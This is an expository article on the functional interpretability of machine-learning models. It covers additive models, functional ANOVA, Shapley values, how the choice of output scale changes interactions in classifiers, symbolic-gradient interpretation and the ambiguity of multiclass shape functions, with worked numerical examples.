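# Functional interpretability beyond regression: classifiers, categorical and mixed inputs, unsupervised learning and reinforcement learning

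## What functional interpretability is and what regression makes easy

Functional interpretability is the degree to which a person can grasp, as a whole, the function that a trained machine-learning model computes. For example, a model that estimates house prices takes the size, age and location of a house and outputs a price. Once training has fixed the model's parameters, the model maps every possible input to an output, and this mapping is its predictor function. A linear formula, a decision tree and a neural network with millions of parameters work very differently, but each computes a predictor function, and a person can ask how the output of any of them depends on the input across the whole range.

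The term comes from Tim Räz, a philosopher at the University of Bern. His preprint *ML Interpretability* (2022) distinguished functional interpretability from several related ideas, and the journal version, *ML interpretability* (2024), kept the definition. Most explanation software deals with single predictions, such as why one applicant's loan application failed. Functional interpretability is global, so it covers the model's predictions for all applicants. It concerns what a model does, and Räz considers the model's inner workings only where they help to explain that. The model does not have to be right about the world, so a person can understand a bad model of house prices perfectly well.

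Räz gives two reasons why functional interpretability matters. Anyone who asks why a model behaves as it does must already know, at least roughly, how it behaves. And people affected by a model's decisions must know what those decisions are before they can contest them.

The word "grasp" in the definition is vague, and Räz borrows two tests for it from the philosophy of science. A person grasps a function to the extent that they can work out what happens to the output when an input changes, or can foresee the function's general behaviour without calculating, often from a picture. Both tests allow degrees, and both concern skills that one person can teach another and check, unlike a mere feeling of understanding.

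### Four readable models

Räz limits the account to regression with continuous inputs and a continuous output, and examines four kinds of model that statisticians already consider interpretable.

The linear model has the form

f(X) = β + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + … + wₙXₙ.

Each weight wᵢ gives the change in the output for one extra unit of the input Xᵢ. That change is the same at every point, so someone who has probed the model at one point knows how it behaves everywhere else. No other kind of model has this property. With two inputs, the graph is a tilted plane.

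A decision tree works quite differently. The standard procedure, CART (short for classification and regression trees), tries every input and every cut-off, keeps the split that fits the data best, repeats the search inside each half, and finally prunes branches that add too little accuracy for their size. The result is a set of box-shaped regions Rᵢ with one constant prediction cᵢ in each:

f(x) = Σ cᵢ · I(x ∈ Rᵢ),

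where I equals 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. Here a probe at one point is worth little, because the value in one box reveals nothing about the value in the next. A reader has to start from the top, with the whole partition, and work down to the values. The tree must also be small. A tree that grows without limit can reproduce any finite data set exactly, and by then it is as unreadable as the data.

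We can understand a function by the form of its formula or by how it partitions the input space. Räz looked for a mathematical property that would explain why both kinds of model are readable, and found none. Small trees are in general not linear, smooth, continuous or monotone (always rising or always falling). The only functions of both kinds are the constants, which give the same answer for every input. Räz rightly counts these as maximally interpretable, so interpretability in this sense does not imply that a model predicts well.

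The other two models loosen the restrictions. Multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS, builds a model from hinge functions. A hinge is zero up to some threshold and then rises in a straight line, or is the mirror image of that. The procedure adds hinges in pairs, can multiply them by terms already in the model, and prunes at the end. The resulting formula is a long sum that is hard to read until someone sorts the terms by the inputs they contain, first those with a single input, then those with two, and so on. The pruning criterion penalises both the number of variables and the number of splits, so it combines a notion of simplicity from linear models with one from trees. Räz points out that no theory determines how to weigh the two.

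A generalized additive model keeps the sum of the linear model but bends its lines:

f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ).

Each fᵢ, called a shape function, is a curve over one input and can take nearly any smooth shape. The fitting procedure adjusts one curve at a time while holding the others fixed, and cycles through them until they converge. The effect of changing one input does not depend on the others, so a reader can understand the whole model from n separate plots.

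A reader can interpret a MARS or additive model in two steps, first using the formula to see which inputs act alone and which act together, then looking at plots of the individual parts to see each one in detail. Much of the work described below tries to preserve these two steps in other settings.

Räz draws from the four cases four dimensions on which interpretability varies. It falls as the number of inputs grows, as the model gets larger, as the curves for single inputs become more irregular, and as interactions become more complex or involve more inputs. There are trade-offs between these dimensions. A small tree can involve three or four inputs jointly and still be easy to read, because each step is a yes-or-no question. Additive models allow very irregular curves but no interactions, while MARS allows some interactions and keeps the pieces simple. Räz concludes that a single interpretability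 score is probably not achievable, and later work on real models supports this. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares two kinds of decision tree by counting nodes, and linear models by counting terms, but offers no common measure for a nearest-neighbour method and a symbolic formula. Counting has limits even within a family of models, since a sparser model is not always more interpretable, as Rudin and colleagues (2021) remark in *Interpretable Machine Learning*.

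### Taking any function apart

In MARS the sorting of terms falls out of the way the procedure builds the model. Statisticians can do the same sorting for a function of any origin, including one that they can only query from outside. The method is functional ANOVA (for "analysis of variance"), and it goes back to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. It writes a function of d inputs as

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … ,

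a constant, plus a main effect for each input, plus an interaction for each pair, each triple and so on, up to all d inputs at once. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give the recipe for independent inputs. The constant f₀ is the average output. To get the main effect of x₁, fix x₁ at a value, average the output over all the other inputs, and subtract f₀. To get the interaction of x₁ and x₂, fix both, average over the rest, and subtract the constant and the two main effects. Each further part follows in the same way: average, then take away everything that the lower parts have already covered.

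The subtraction matters because without it the split would be arbitrary. Anyone could move a piece of the x₁ curve into the (x₁, x₂) surface and still have a correct sum. Functional ANOVA rules this out with an orthogonality condition. For every set S of inputs, and every function g that uses only some of the inputs in S,

E[f_S(X) · g(X)] = 0.

In words, an interaction must be uncorrelated with anything that a person could express with fewer of its inputs. What remains in it is purely joint. If the inputs are independent of one another, a stronger result follows: any two different parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. The variance share of a part is then its own variance divided by the total, a quantity that engineers know as a Sobol index. (For dependent inputs the simple recipe fails, and Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional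 ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, worked out a replacement for categories, as they did for continuous inputs in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026).)

Two indices are commonly used to summarize each input. The first-order index counts only the input's main effect, and the total index adds every interaction that involves the input. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) explains that an input interacts little with the others when its two indices are close, and strongly when the gap between them is large.

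With d inputs, the method produces 2ᵈ parts, which is over a million for twenty inputs. It helps a human reader only if the constant, the main effects and a few pairs account for most of the variance. This isn't guaranteed, but main effects and pairs often captured most of the variance in the tabular data sets that Ferrere and colleagues tried.

Partial dependence, introduced in Friedman's *Greedy function approximation* (2001), is the version of a main effect that practitioners most often plot. Each point on the curve is computed by setting one input to the same value in every row of the data, leaving the other inputs unchanged, running the model and averaging the outputs. When the inputs are independent, the curve is the main effect plus the constant f₀, and *PDD-SHAP* (2022) notes the matching correspondence for pairs of inputs. Because the curve is an average, it can hide interactions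 that make an input act differently in different cases, as the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used software library, warns.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Applied to a model, the "members" are the inputs. Start from the average output and reveal the inputs of one case one at a time. Each revelation moves the expected output up or down, and the Shapley value of an input is the move it causes, averaged over all possible orders of revelation. As a formula,

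φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S of inputs without i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. Shapley proved that this is the only division with a short list of reasonable properties: the contributions add up to the full amount, members who always contribute equally get equal shares, a member who never changes anything gets nothing, and the shares of two games add when the games do.

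Functional ANOVA gives a much shorter way to write the Shapley value. For independent inputs, an input's Shapley value is its main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to (half of each pairwise interaction, a third of each three-way interaction, and so on). This describes a single prediction. Owen and Prieur describe a global version that divides up the output's variance, and for independent inputs it always falls between the first-order and total indices. Both versions combine an input's main effect and its interactions into one number. This is convenient for ranking inputs, but it loses the distinction between main effects and interactions, which is useful for understanding the function.

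### An example by hand

Take two independent inputs, each equal to −1 or +1 with even odds, and the function

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁·x₂.

There are only four cases, so a table can hold everything.

| x₁ | x₂ | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction | Output | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1/2 | −3/2 |
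| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −3/2 | 1/2 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |

The average output is (3 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = 0, so the constant is zero. When x₁ is +1, the output is 3 or −1, which averages to 1. When x₁ is −1, the output is always −1. The main effect of x₁ is therefore x₁ itself, and by symmetry the main effect of x₂ is x₂. Subtracting both from the output leaves the interaction, x₁·x₂. Each of these three parts is −1 or +1 equally often, so each has variance 1, which is one third of the output's variance of (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3. Each input therefore has a first-order index of one third and a total index, which includes the interaction, of two thirds. The Shapley method splits the interaction's variance equally between the two inputs, so each gets 1 + 1/2 = 3/2, half of the total.

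Raising x₁ increases the output by 4 when x₂ is +1 and leaves it unchanged when x₂ is −1. The partial dependence curve for x₁ rises from −1 to +1, which suggests an increase of 2 that occurs in neither case.

The Shapley values need equal care, because they compare knowing an input's value with not knowing it, rather than measuring the effect of changing the input. In the second row, x₁ has a Shapley value of +1/2, although switching x₁ to −1 would leave the output at −1. The value is an average over the two orders in which the inputs can be revealed. If x₁ = +1 is revealed first, the expected output rises from 0 to 1. If it is revealed second, the expected output doesn't change, because x₂ = −1 has already determined it. The average of 1 and 0 is 1/2.

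It also depends on how one treats unknown inputs. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) distinguish three options: replace the unknown inputs with a fixed baseline, average over their overall distribution, or average over their distribution given the known inputs. When the inputs are independent, the two kinds of averaging agree, but a fixed baseline can still give a different result. If the baseline in the example is (−1, −1), moving either input alone to +1 changes nothing and moving both raises the output by 4, so the main effects vanish and the function looks like pure interaction. In *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022) trace much of the trouble with SHAP, the most popular software for Shapley values, to this choice of reference.

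Even the variance shares depend on both the function and the input distribution. If each input is +1 nine times out of ten, f stays the same, but the interaction's share drops from a third to about 5 percent, and the two main effects have about 47 percent each. A claim like "interactions hardly matter in this model" is incomplete unless it specifies the input distribution.

The function f in the table can be understood in both ways, as a sum of three equally important parts (by form) or as a tree with two splits (by partition). The tree outputs 3 if both inputs are +1 and −1 otherwise. Most people will find the tree easier here, but the sum would be much easier if there were twenty inputs that each changed the output a little.

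### Does a person need to look inside?

All of these tools treat the model as something that receives inputs and returns outputs. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue that this cannot yield an understanding of a complex system as a whole. They think researchers should study a neural network as biologists study an organism, by finding its working parts, establishing what each one does, and showing how they produce the behaviour together. They call the way the parts work together the system's "functional organisation", which is nearly the opposite of what Räz means by "functional". Their criticism begins with methods for single predictions, but a footnote extends it to methods that describe whole models.

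Kästner and Crook illustrate the problem with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. In 2021 researchers found that sticking a paper label reading "phone" on an apple made CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this, and highlighting the label as the decisive part of the image would not have explained it. When researchers looked inside the model, they found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the failure easy to explain and to predict for other objects. Kästner and Crook add that nobody can test a large model on every possible input, so safety in new situations requires knowledge of its parts. Their main worked example is a study of an older image classifier, InceptionV1. Researchers reduced some 50,000 of its parameters to a simple procedure for detecting curves, then set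 the weights of a copy by hand to check that it responded in much the same way.

A defender of the functional view can answer much of this. CLIP's mislabelling of the apple is a fact about its predictor function, which gives this output for inputs of this sort. Studying the neurons gave researchers a way to discover that fact and generalise it. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, distinguishes what a person wants to explain from what they use to explain it. Someone can want to understand only the function and still use the model's internals to do so. On this view, mechanistic research is one way to achieve functional interpretability. Kästner and Crook themselves regard the two kinds of method as complementary, and they accept that mechanistic work takes so much more skill, time and money that it may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high.

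The argument about new situations also depends on the model. A person can read off the output of a tree with five leaves, or an additive model with six curves, for an input that nobody has tried. Nobody has a description like that for an image classifier, and Räz places deep networks at the unreadable end of all four dimensions. For these networks, Kästner and Crook are right about method, since watching outputs is a poor way to find rare failures. They are also right that even a complete description of the function leaves something out. Engineers may want to repair a fault by changing a component, and the function alone may not be enough to identify the right change, because two networks that compute the same function can need different repairs.

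### Five things that regression supplies

Räz's 2024 article ends with a list of work still to do. The list starts with "the case of classification problems, and of different kinds of inputs (discrete, mixed etc.)" and ends with unsupervised learning, where the data come without correct answers, and reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting. The tools above do not automatically transfer to these settings, because they rely on five features of regression.

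1. The output is one number, which functional ANOVA can split into a sum. Classifiers with many classes remove this, because they return a score for every class, and so do encoders, which return a whole vector.
2. Differences in the output have a meaning: ten thousand euros more is the same amount at any price. Two-class classifiers remove this, because a step from 0.98 to 0.99 equals a step from 0.50 to 0.51 in probability but is far larger in log-odds, and a bare label has no step sizes at all.
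3. The inputs are continuous and ordered, so that curves and slopes make sense. Categorical inputs such as blood group remove this, and mixed inputs remove it for some columns and leave it for others.
4. The inputs come from a fixed distribution, over which all the averages run. Reinforcement learning removes this, because the agent's own choices help to determine which situations it meets.
5. The predictions fix the function, at least for the inputs that occur: two regression models that agree on all of them are the same function there. Clusterings remove this, because the groups stay the same when someone swaps their numbers, and learned representations remove it, because all distances survive a rotation of the axes.

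## Two-class classifiers: choosing which output to explain

A two-class classifier usually computes a score, converts it into a probability, and compares the probability with a threshold. A model that screens loan applications, for example, adds up the evidence that an applicant will default, turns the total into a probability of default, and refuses the loan if that probability exceeds the threshold. The score, the probability and the decision are different functions of the same inputs, so a true description of one can be false of the others. Anyone describing the classifier as a whole therefore has to choose whether to explain the score (in log-odds), the probability or the label.

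If p is the probability of the positive class, the log-odds are

s = ln( p / (1 − p) ),

and the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), turns them back into a probability. Log-odds of 0 mean even chances, and each extra unit multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by about 2.7. The label is 1 if p reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. (Networks with one score per class need no fourth scale, because only the difference between the two scores affects the probability.)

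A reader can use log-odds to see how strongly each input counts as evidence, probabilities to see how often to expect the outcome among similar cases (if the model is well calibrated), and labels to see what the system will do. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, give the example of a bank that uses the same model's probabilities to estimate its overall default rate and its decisions to accept or reject applicants.

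### How the scale creates and removes interactions

Take a classifier with two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and

log-odds = −3 + 2x₁ + 2x₂.

With a threshold of 0.5, its outputs are as follows.

| x₁ | x₂ | Log-odds | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.047 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | 0.731 | 1 |

To find the interaction on any scale, compute

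D = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

D is how much more x₁ raises the output when x₂ is 1 than when x₂ is 0. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* applies the same formula to the response rates of patients who receive two treatments together. In functional ANOVA, the interaction equals +D/4 in two of the four cases and −D/4 in the other two, so its variance is (D/4)². The main effect of x₁ is plus or minus half the difference between the average outputs at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 0.

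On the log-odds scale, D = 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0. The average output rises from −2 to 0 as x₁ goes from 0 to 1, so each main effect takes the values ±1 and has variance 1.

On the probability scale, D = 0.731 − 0.269 − 0.269 + 0.047 = 0.240, and the interaction's variance is 0.060² = 0.0036. The average probability rises from 0.158 to 0.500, so each main effect is ±0.171, with variance 0.0292.

For the labels, D = 1, and the interaction's variance is 1/16. The average label rises from 0 to 1/2 between the two values of either input, so each main effect is ±1/4 and its variance is also 1/16.

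| Output scale | Variance of each main effect | Variance of the interaction | Total variance | Interaction's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Probability | 0.0292 | 0.0036 | 0.0620 | about 6% |
| Label | 1/16 | 1/16 | 3/16 | one third |

Multiplying the labels by 4 and subtracting 1 gives the hand-worked function from the previous section, so the variance shares are the same. If the bank lowers the threshold to 0.2, the labels become 0, 1, 1 and 1, and D becomes −1. The interaction still accounts for a third of the variance, but with the opposite sign. The rule now requires only one of the inputs instead of both, although the evidence has not changed.

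Statisticians have long known that interactions depend on the scale. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome turns the function into a sum. The interaction on probabilities in the example is removable by the log-odds transformation. An interaction is not removable if an input raises the outcome in one group and lowers it in another, because no increasing transformation of the outcome can give the two effects the same direction. In a large British study, women of normal weight who had used one type of hormone-replacement therapy had 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer of those who had not, but obese women who had used it had 0.67 times the risk of obese women who had not.

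Two inputs that both affect the output usually interact on at least one scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a medical review, states that they always interact on at least one of the two scales epidemiologists use most, differences and ratios of probabilities. The rule has exceptions when differences of log-odds replace ratios. For example, probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 give D = 0 both as probabilities and as log-odds, because they lie symmetrically around one half. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) accordingly defines "no interaction" separately for each scale.

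Shapley values also change with the scale. For the case x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 in the table, they are +1 and −1 on log-odds, so they cancel out. On probabilities they are about +0.14 and −0.20, and on labels +1/8 and −3/8, so x₂ looks more important. Kumar and Chandran derived formulas for models with two normally distributed inputs and found that the scales can differ in the baseline, in which input matters most, and even in whether an input pushes the output up or down. If both inputs are exactly average and the average log-odds are positive, both Shapley values are zero on log-odds but positive on probabilities. This happens because learning an input's value reduces uncertainty, even when that value is average. The sigmoid flattens out above one half, so uncertainty about the log-odds lowers the expected probability, and removing some of that uncertainty raises it.

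Shapley values and partial dependence both average over unknown inputs, so their results depend on the scale used for averaging as well as the scale of the final output. Averaging log-odds and then applying the sigmoid can give a different probability from averaging the probabilities directly. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) considers a case where the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Their average is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The two probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, average 0.74, or log-odds of only 1.05. In credit scoring, where lenders must give reasons for a refusal, the two procedures can produce different reasons. Careful comparisons now fix these details in advance. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), for instance, requires all the methods it compares on a given model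 to explain the same single-number output.

### The case for log-odds

Many classifiers are simple only on the log-odds scale. There, logistic regression is a weighted sum of the inputs, and an additive classifier is a sum of shape functions:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

As in regression, the curves and the constant α describe the whole predictor function. Moving xᵢ from a to b changes the log-odds by fᵢ(b) − fᵢ(a), whatever the other inputs are. In *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification*, Chang (2026) recommends such models for medical research because a curve can show that a risk levels off or is U-shaped, but warns that adding only single-input curves can miss interactions.

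Several kinds of explanation coincide on the log-odds scale. If we average unknown inputs over their overall distribution, an input's Shapley value in an additive model is its shape function minus that function's average. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (Lemaire and Clérot, 2026) proves this for weighted naive Bayes, which adds up one piece of evidence per feature. The explanations no longer agree on the probability scale. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) advises explaining log-odds where possible, since probabilities are inherently non-additive.

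A model of pneumonia risk shows how much a person can read from such curves. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues used records of 14,199 patients, about 11 percent of whom died, to predict the probability of death from 46 features. Their model has one shape function per feature and ten pairwise interactions, which a reader can view as heat maps. It was slightly more accurate than a random forest, which averages many decision trees and which nobody can read as a whole. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for the forest.

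The curve for age is flat at −0.27 from 18 to 50. It rises slowly until 66 and then quickly, crosses zero at about 70, reaches +0.35 at 86, and levels off at around 90. It has small jumps at 67 and 86, and a drop above 100 that Caruana and colleagues attribute to the small number of patients that old. The rise from −0.27 to +0.35 adds 0.62 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of death by e^0.62, or about 1.9. Two of the heat maps also involve age, one with breathing rate and one with cancer, so a complete account of age must include them.

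The curves also revealed that, in the model, asthma lowers the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern is in the data because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they did better than average. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would endanger these patients. Researchers in the 1990s had found the same pattern in a set of readable rules, and declined to test a more accurate neural network on patients because they couldn't tell what else it had picked up. In the additive model, a doctor can set the asthma term to zero or redraw it. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the unedited model is right for an insurer, who wants to predict deaths under existing care. He also advises being suspicious of jumps at round numbers, which nearly always come from human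 habits or policies.

### The case for probabilities and labels

Classifiers affect people through probabilities and decisions, and the same change in log-odds can have very different effects on these. The climb in the age curve raises the probability of death from about 8 percent to about 14 percent for a patient whose other risk factors are average, but from 43 to 59 percent for a patient whose other factors put the log-odds at 0. A small change in an input with weight β changes the probability by β·p(1 − p) per unit, which is largest at p = 0.5 and close to 0 when p is near 0 or 1. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes a common compromise, the average marginal effect, which averages this slope over everyone in the data. It is easier to communicate than a log-odds weight, but it hides the variation between people.

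Berrington de González and Cox consider it a mistake to remove an interaction by moving to a scale that nobody can interpret. They see merit in using plain probabilities for public health, because differences in probability translate directly into numbers of people. In a lung cancer study they discuss, smoking alone multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos alone by 10.2, and both together by 43.1. If the effects multiplied, the combined figure would be about 221, so the two exposures interact strongly on a ratio scale. If the extra risks added up, it would be 30.9, which was not statistically significantly different from 43.1. The researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. The additive scale was the right one for this question, and it suggested that they did not, because smoking added about the same absolute risk with or without asbestos exposure.

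Labels are the natural choice for someone contesting a decision. In the worked example, if a person with x₁ = x₂ = 0 changes only x₁, their probability rises from 0.047 to 0.269 but the decision stays the same. Sometimes, as here, the label function is also the easiest to state. But labels are a poor basis for Shapley values. Kumar and Chandran show that Shapley values computed from labels jump at the threshold, so two almost identical applicants can receive very different explanations.

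For an additive classifier, the log-odds are the best output to explain first. Together with the threshold, they determine the probabilities and the labels, but the labels alone do not determine the log-odds. A reader can read the structure from the curves, then convert a particular change in log-odds into a change in probability or decision for a given starting point. The case for log-odds is weaker for a small decision tree, which may be simplest to explain through its labels, and for a neural network whose log-odds have no readable form.

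### Finding the quantity behind a classifier

A network's log-odds can be complicated even when the rule it has learned is simple. Suppose a network classifies points as inside or outside the ellipse g = 1, where g = x₁² + 2x₂². Its log-odds might be g − 1, g³ − 1, or a more complicated function that also increases with g and is zero at g = 1. All of these give the same labels at a probability threshold of 0.5. They also rank all points in the same order, so their AUCs are identical. In regression, the target values would rule out all but one of them.

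*Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients* (Wetzel, 2024) treats two functions f and g as equivalent if f = φ(g) for some invertible function φ, and concludes that interpreters should look for g and ignore φ. Equivalent functions have the same level sets, the curves or surfaces along which the output is constant, like two maps with the same contour lines but different heights written on them. Removable interactions fit this definition, because an interaction is removable when some increasing transformation of the output gives a sum with the same level sets.

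Wetzel's method relies on the gradient, the vector of slopes with respect to each input. By the chain rule,

∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) · ∇g(x).

At any given point φ′ is a single number, so applying an increasing function φ changes the length of the gradient but not its direction. Dividing each gradient by its length removes the effect of φ. If the inputs of the worked example were continuous, the gradient would be (2, 2) everywhere for the log-odds and p(1 − p)·(2, 2) for the probability. Both normalise to (0.71, 0.71), as does the gradient of x₁ + x₂.

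The procedure has these steps:

1. Train a neural network on the two classes and remove the final sigmoid, leaving the log-odds f.
2. Discard points where the network is almost certain (probabilities below 0.0001 or above 0.9999), compute the gradient of f at the remaining points, and scale each gradient to length 1.
3. Run a genetic algorithm that builds and mutates formulas from the inputs, constants, the four arithmetic operations, sine and exponential. Keep the formulas whose own normalised gradients come closest to the network's, measured by mean squared error.
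4. Choose from the resulting list, which trades accuracy against complexity. The right formula often sits where a little extra complexity brings the largest gain in accuracy.
5. If the threshold or the probabilities matter, fit f as a function of the chosen formula. Gradients ignore added constants, so the search itself loses the threshold, but this last fit involves only one variable and is easy.

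Wetzel tested the method on artificial data sets of 10,000 points with two to six inputs, each labelled by a known rule with 1 percent noise. The first six data sets gave these results.

| Quantity behind the labels | What the search found |
|---|---|
| x₁² + 2x₂² | The same formula |
| x₁² + 3x₁x₂ + 2x₂² | A weighted sum of x₁ and x₂; its rescaled square has coefficients 2.81 and 1.97 in place of 3 and 2 |
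| x₁² + sin(x₂ + x₃) | The same formula |
| exp(x₁ − x₂) − πx₃ | After a transformation, the same form with 3.125 in place of π |
| x₁ · exp(−0.5(x₂² + x₃²)) | The same form with 0.479 in place of 0.5 |
| x₁x₂ / ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) | x₁x₂ − ((x₃ − x₄)² + (x₅ − x₆)²) |

Wetzel counts four of these as exact and two as very good approximations. The last row deserves a harsher verdict, because the search found the boundary but not the quantity that defines it. The true rule depends on whether the ratio exceeds 1, which is equivalent to the difference exceeding 0, so the formula gives correct labels with the right threshold. But its other level sets are wrong. A numerator and denominator of 2 and 1 give the same ratio as 4 and 2, but the differences are 1 and 2. In the fifth experiment, the correct form appeared on a flat stretch of the list, where nothing would have singled it out for someone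 who didn't already know the answer.

A more direct approach is to search for a formula that reproduces the labels. It found only three of the six rules, although it recovered their thresholds almost exactly. Wetzel suggests that it does worse because it learns only from points on the wrong side of the boundary, while the gradient method learns from every point. In a seventh experiment, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ were both above 1 in one class and both below 1 in the other, so either product was enough to tell the classes apart. The direct search returned x₁x₂. The gradient method found that the network used x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and a comparison with the network's log-odds confirmed it. A surrogate can thus match a classifier's labels on all the available data and still describe a different function. In this experiment, the surrogate and the classifier can disagree on cases where one product is high and the other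 low.

All seven rules were already short formulas, so the experiments do not show how often a classifier trained on real data has one. The method also needs smooth functions, which excludes categorical inputs, and a connected set of possible inputs, because φ could otherwise differ between regions. Even then, matching gradient directions guarantee equivalence only if each level set is in one piece. If a function has two hills, stretching the top of only one keeps every gradient direction the same, but the new function is not equivalent to the original. Wetzel's proof does not account for this case. Within these limits the method is quite general, and it can also be used to search for formulas for neurons inside a network or for the outputs of an encoder.

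### Sensitivity indices for labels

Sometimes an outsider can see only the predicted labels. These have no useful gradients because they are constant except at the decision boundary, where they jump. Variance shares can still be computed by coding the labels as 0 and 1. A first-order index of zero for gender, for example, then means that the model accepts men and women at the same rate.

Gamboa, Klein and Lagnoux (2015), in *Sensitivity analysis based on Cramér von Mises distance*, proposed an index that uses the whole distribution of the output instead of just its variance. For every possible cut-off t, it turns the output Z into a yes-or-no question, whether Z ≤ t, and measures how much the answer depends on the input. It then averages over cut-offs, giving more weight to those where outputs are common:

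Cramér–von Mises index of xᵢ = ∫ Var( P(Z ≤ t | xᵢ) ) dF(t) / ∫ F(t)(1 − F(t)) dF(t),

where F(t) is the overall probability that Z ≤ t. For labels of 0 and 1 only one cut-off matters, and the index reduces to the ordinary first-order variance share. Its advantage over variance shares appears when Z is a score. A rising transformation of the output changes the cut-offs but not the questions, so log-odds and probabilities always give the same index.

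This index agrees across scales, but it can report interaction where the log-odds have none, as the worked example shows. The log-odds there take three values, so there are two informative cut-offs. One separates the case where both inputs are 0 from the rest, and the other separates the cases where at least one input is 0 from the rest. At each cut-off, x₁ alone accounts for 1/16 of a total variance of 3/16. Each input therefore has an index of one third, and the remaining third counts as interaction, even though the log-odds are a pure sum. This happens because the index treats every output as a collection of labels, which makes it agree across scales but also makes it include the interaction in those labels.

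*Sensitivity analysis in general metric spaces* (2020) extends the approach to any output for which one can define a distance, including outputs with no natural order. Both versions assume independent inputs. Gamboa and colleagues note that one can compute their index for dependent inputs, but it is then hard to interpret. They also write that an index of zero means the input is unimportant, which is true of the total index but not of the first-order one. For example, if the label is 1 exactly when two fair coin flips differ, each flip has a first-order index of zero, yet changing either one always changes the label.

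An index also contains much less information than a curve. It does not show the direction of an effect or the range of values over which it occurs, and Gamboa and colleagues point out that two inputs with different influences can have the same index. For the pneumonia model, an index for age would not show that risk is flat until 50 and steep after 66. An index for asthma would not help in finding the dangerous term, because it would be the same if asthma raised the risk by as much as it now lowers it.

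## Classifiers with many classes: when curves mislead

In a two-class additive model, one curve per feature is enough, and a rising curve always means a rising probability. With three or more classes, the curve for a class can rise while the probability of that class falls. The model is still additive, but each probability now depends on the curves of all the classes, and the curves are partly arbitrary.

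A classifier with many classes usually computes one score per class, the logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. In an additive model each logit is a sum of shape functions:

P(class k) = exp(Fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ),

Fₖ(x) = αₖ + f₁ₖ(x₁) + f₂ₖ(x₂) + … + fₙₖ(xₙ).

The sum in the denominator runs over all classes, and each feature has one curve per class. New models such as *FlagGAM* (2026) still use this form, so what follows also applies to them.

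### One classifier, endlessly many sets of curves

Choose any function g(x₁) and add it to every class's curve for the first feature. All the logits grow by the same amount, and the probability of class k becomes

exp(Fₖ + g) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ + g) = exp(g) · exp(Fₖ) / [ exp(g) · Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ) ] = exp(Fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Fⱼ).

The factor exp(g) cancels, so the probabilities stay the same for every input. Since g can be any function, and the same applies to every feature, one classifier has infinitely many equivalent sets of shape functions. They all fit the data equally well, so the set a user sees depends on the details of the fitting procedure.

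*Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with six toy models, each with three classes and a single feature. All six make identical predictions. As the feature increases, the probability of class A rises and the probabilities of B and C fall. But the models' curves look very different. All three curves rise in the first model and fall in the second. In the third, two rise and one falls. In the fourth, two fall at first and then all three rise. The fifth has a big drop in the middle, and the curves of the sixth oscillate. Someone who looked at the third model, where the curve for B rises, would conclude that B becomes more likely as the feature increases, when it actually becomes less likely.

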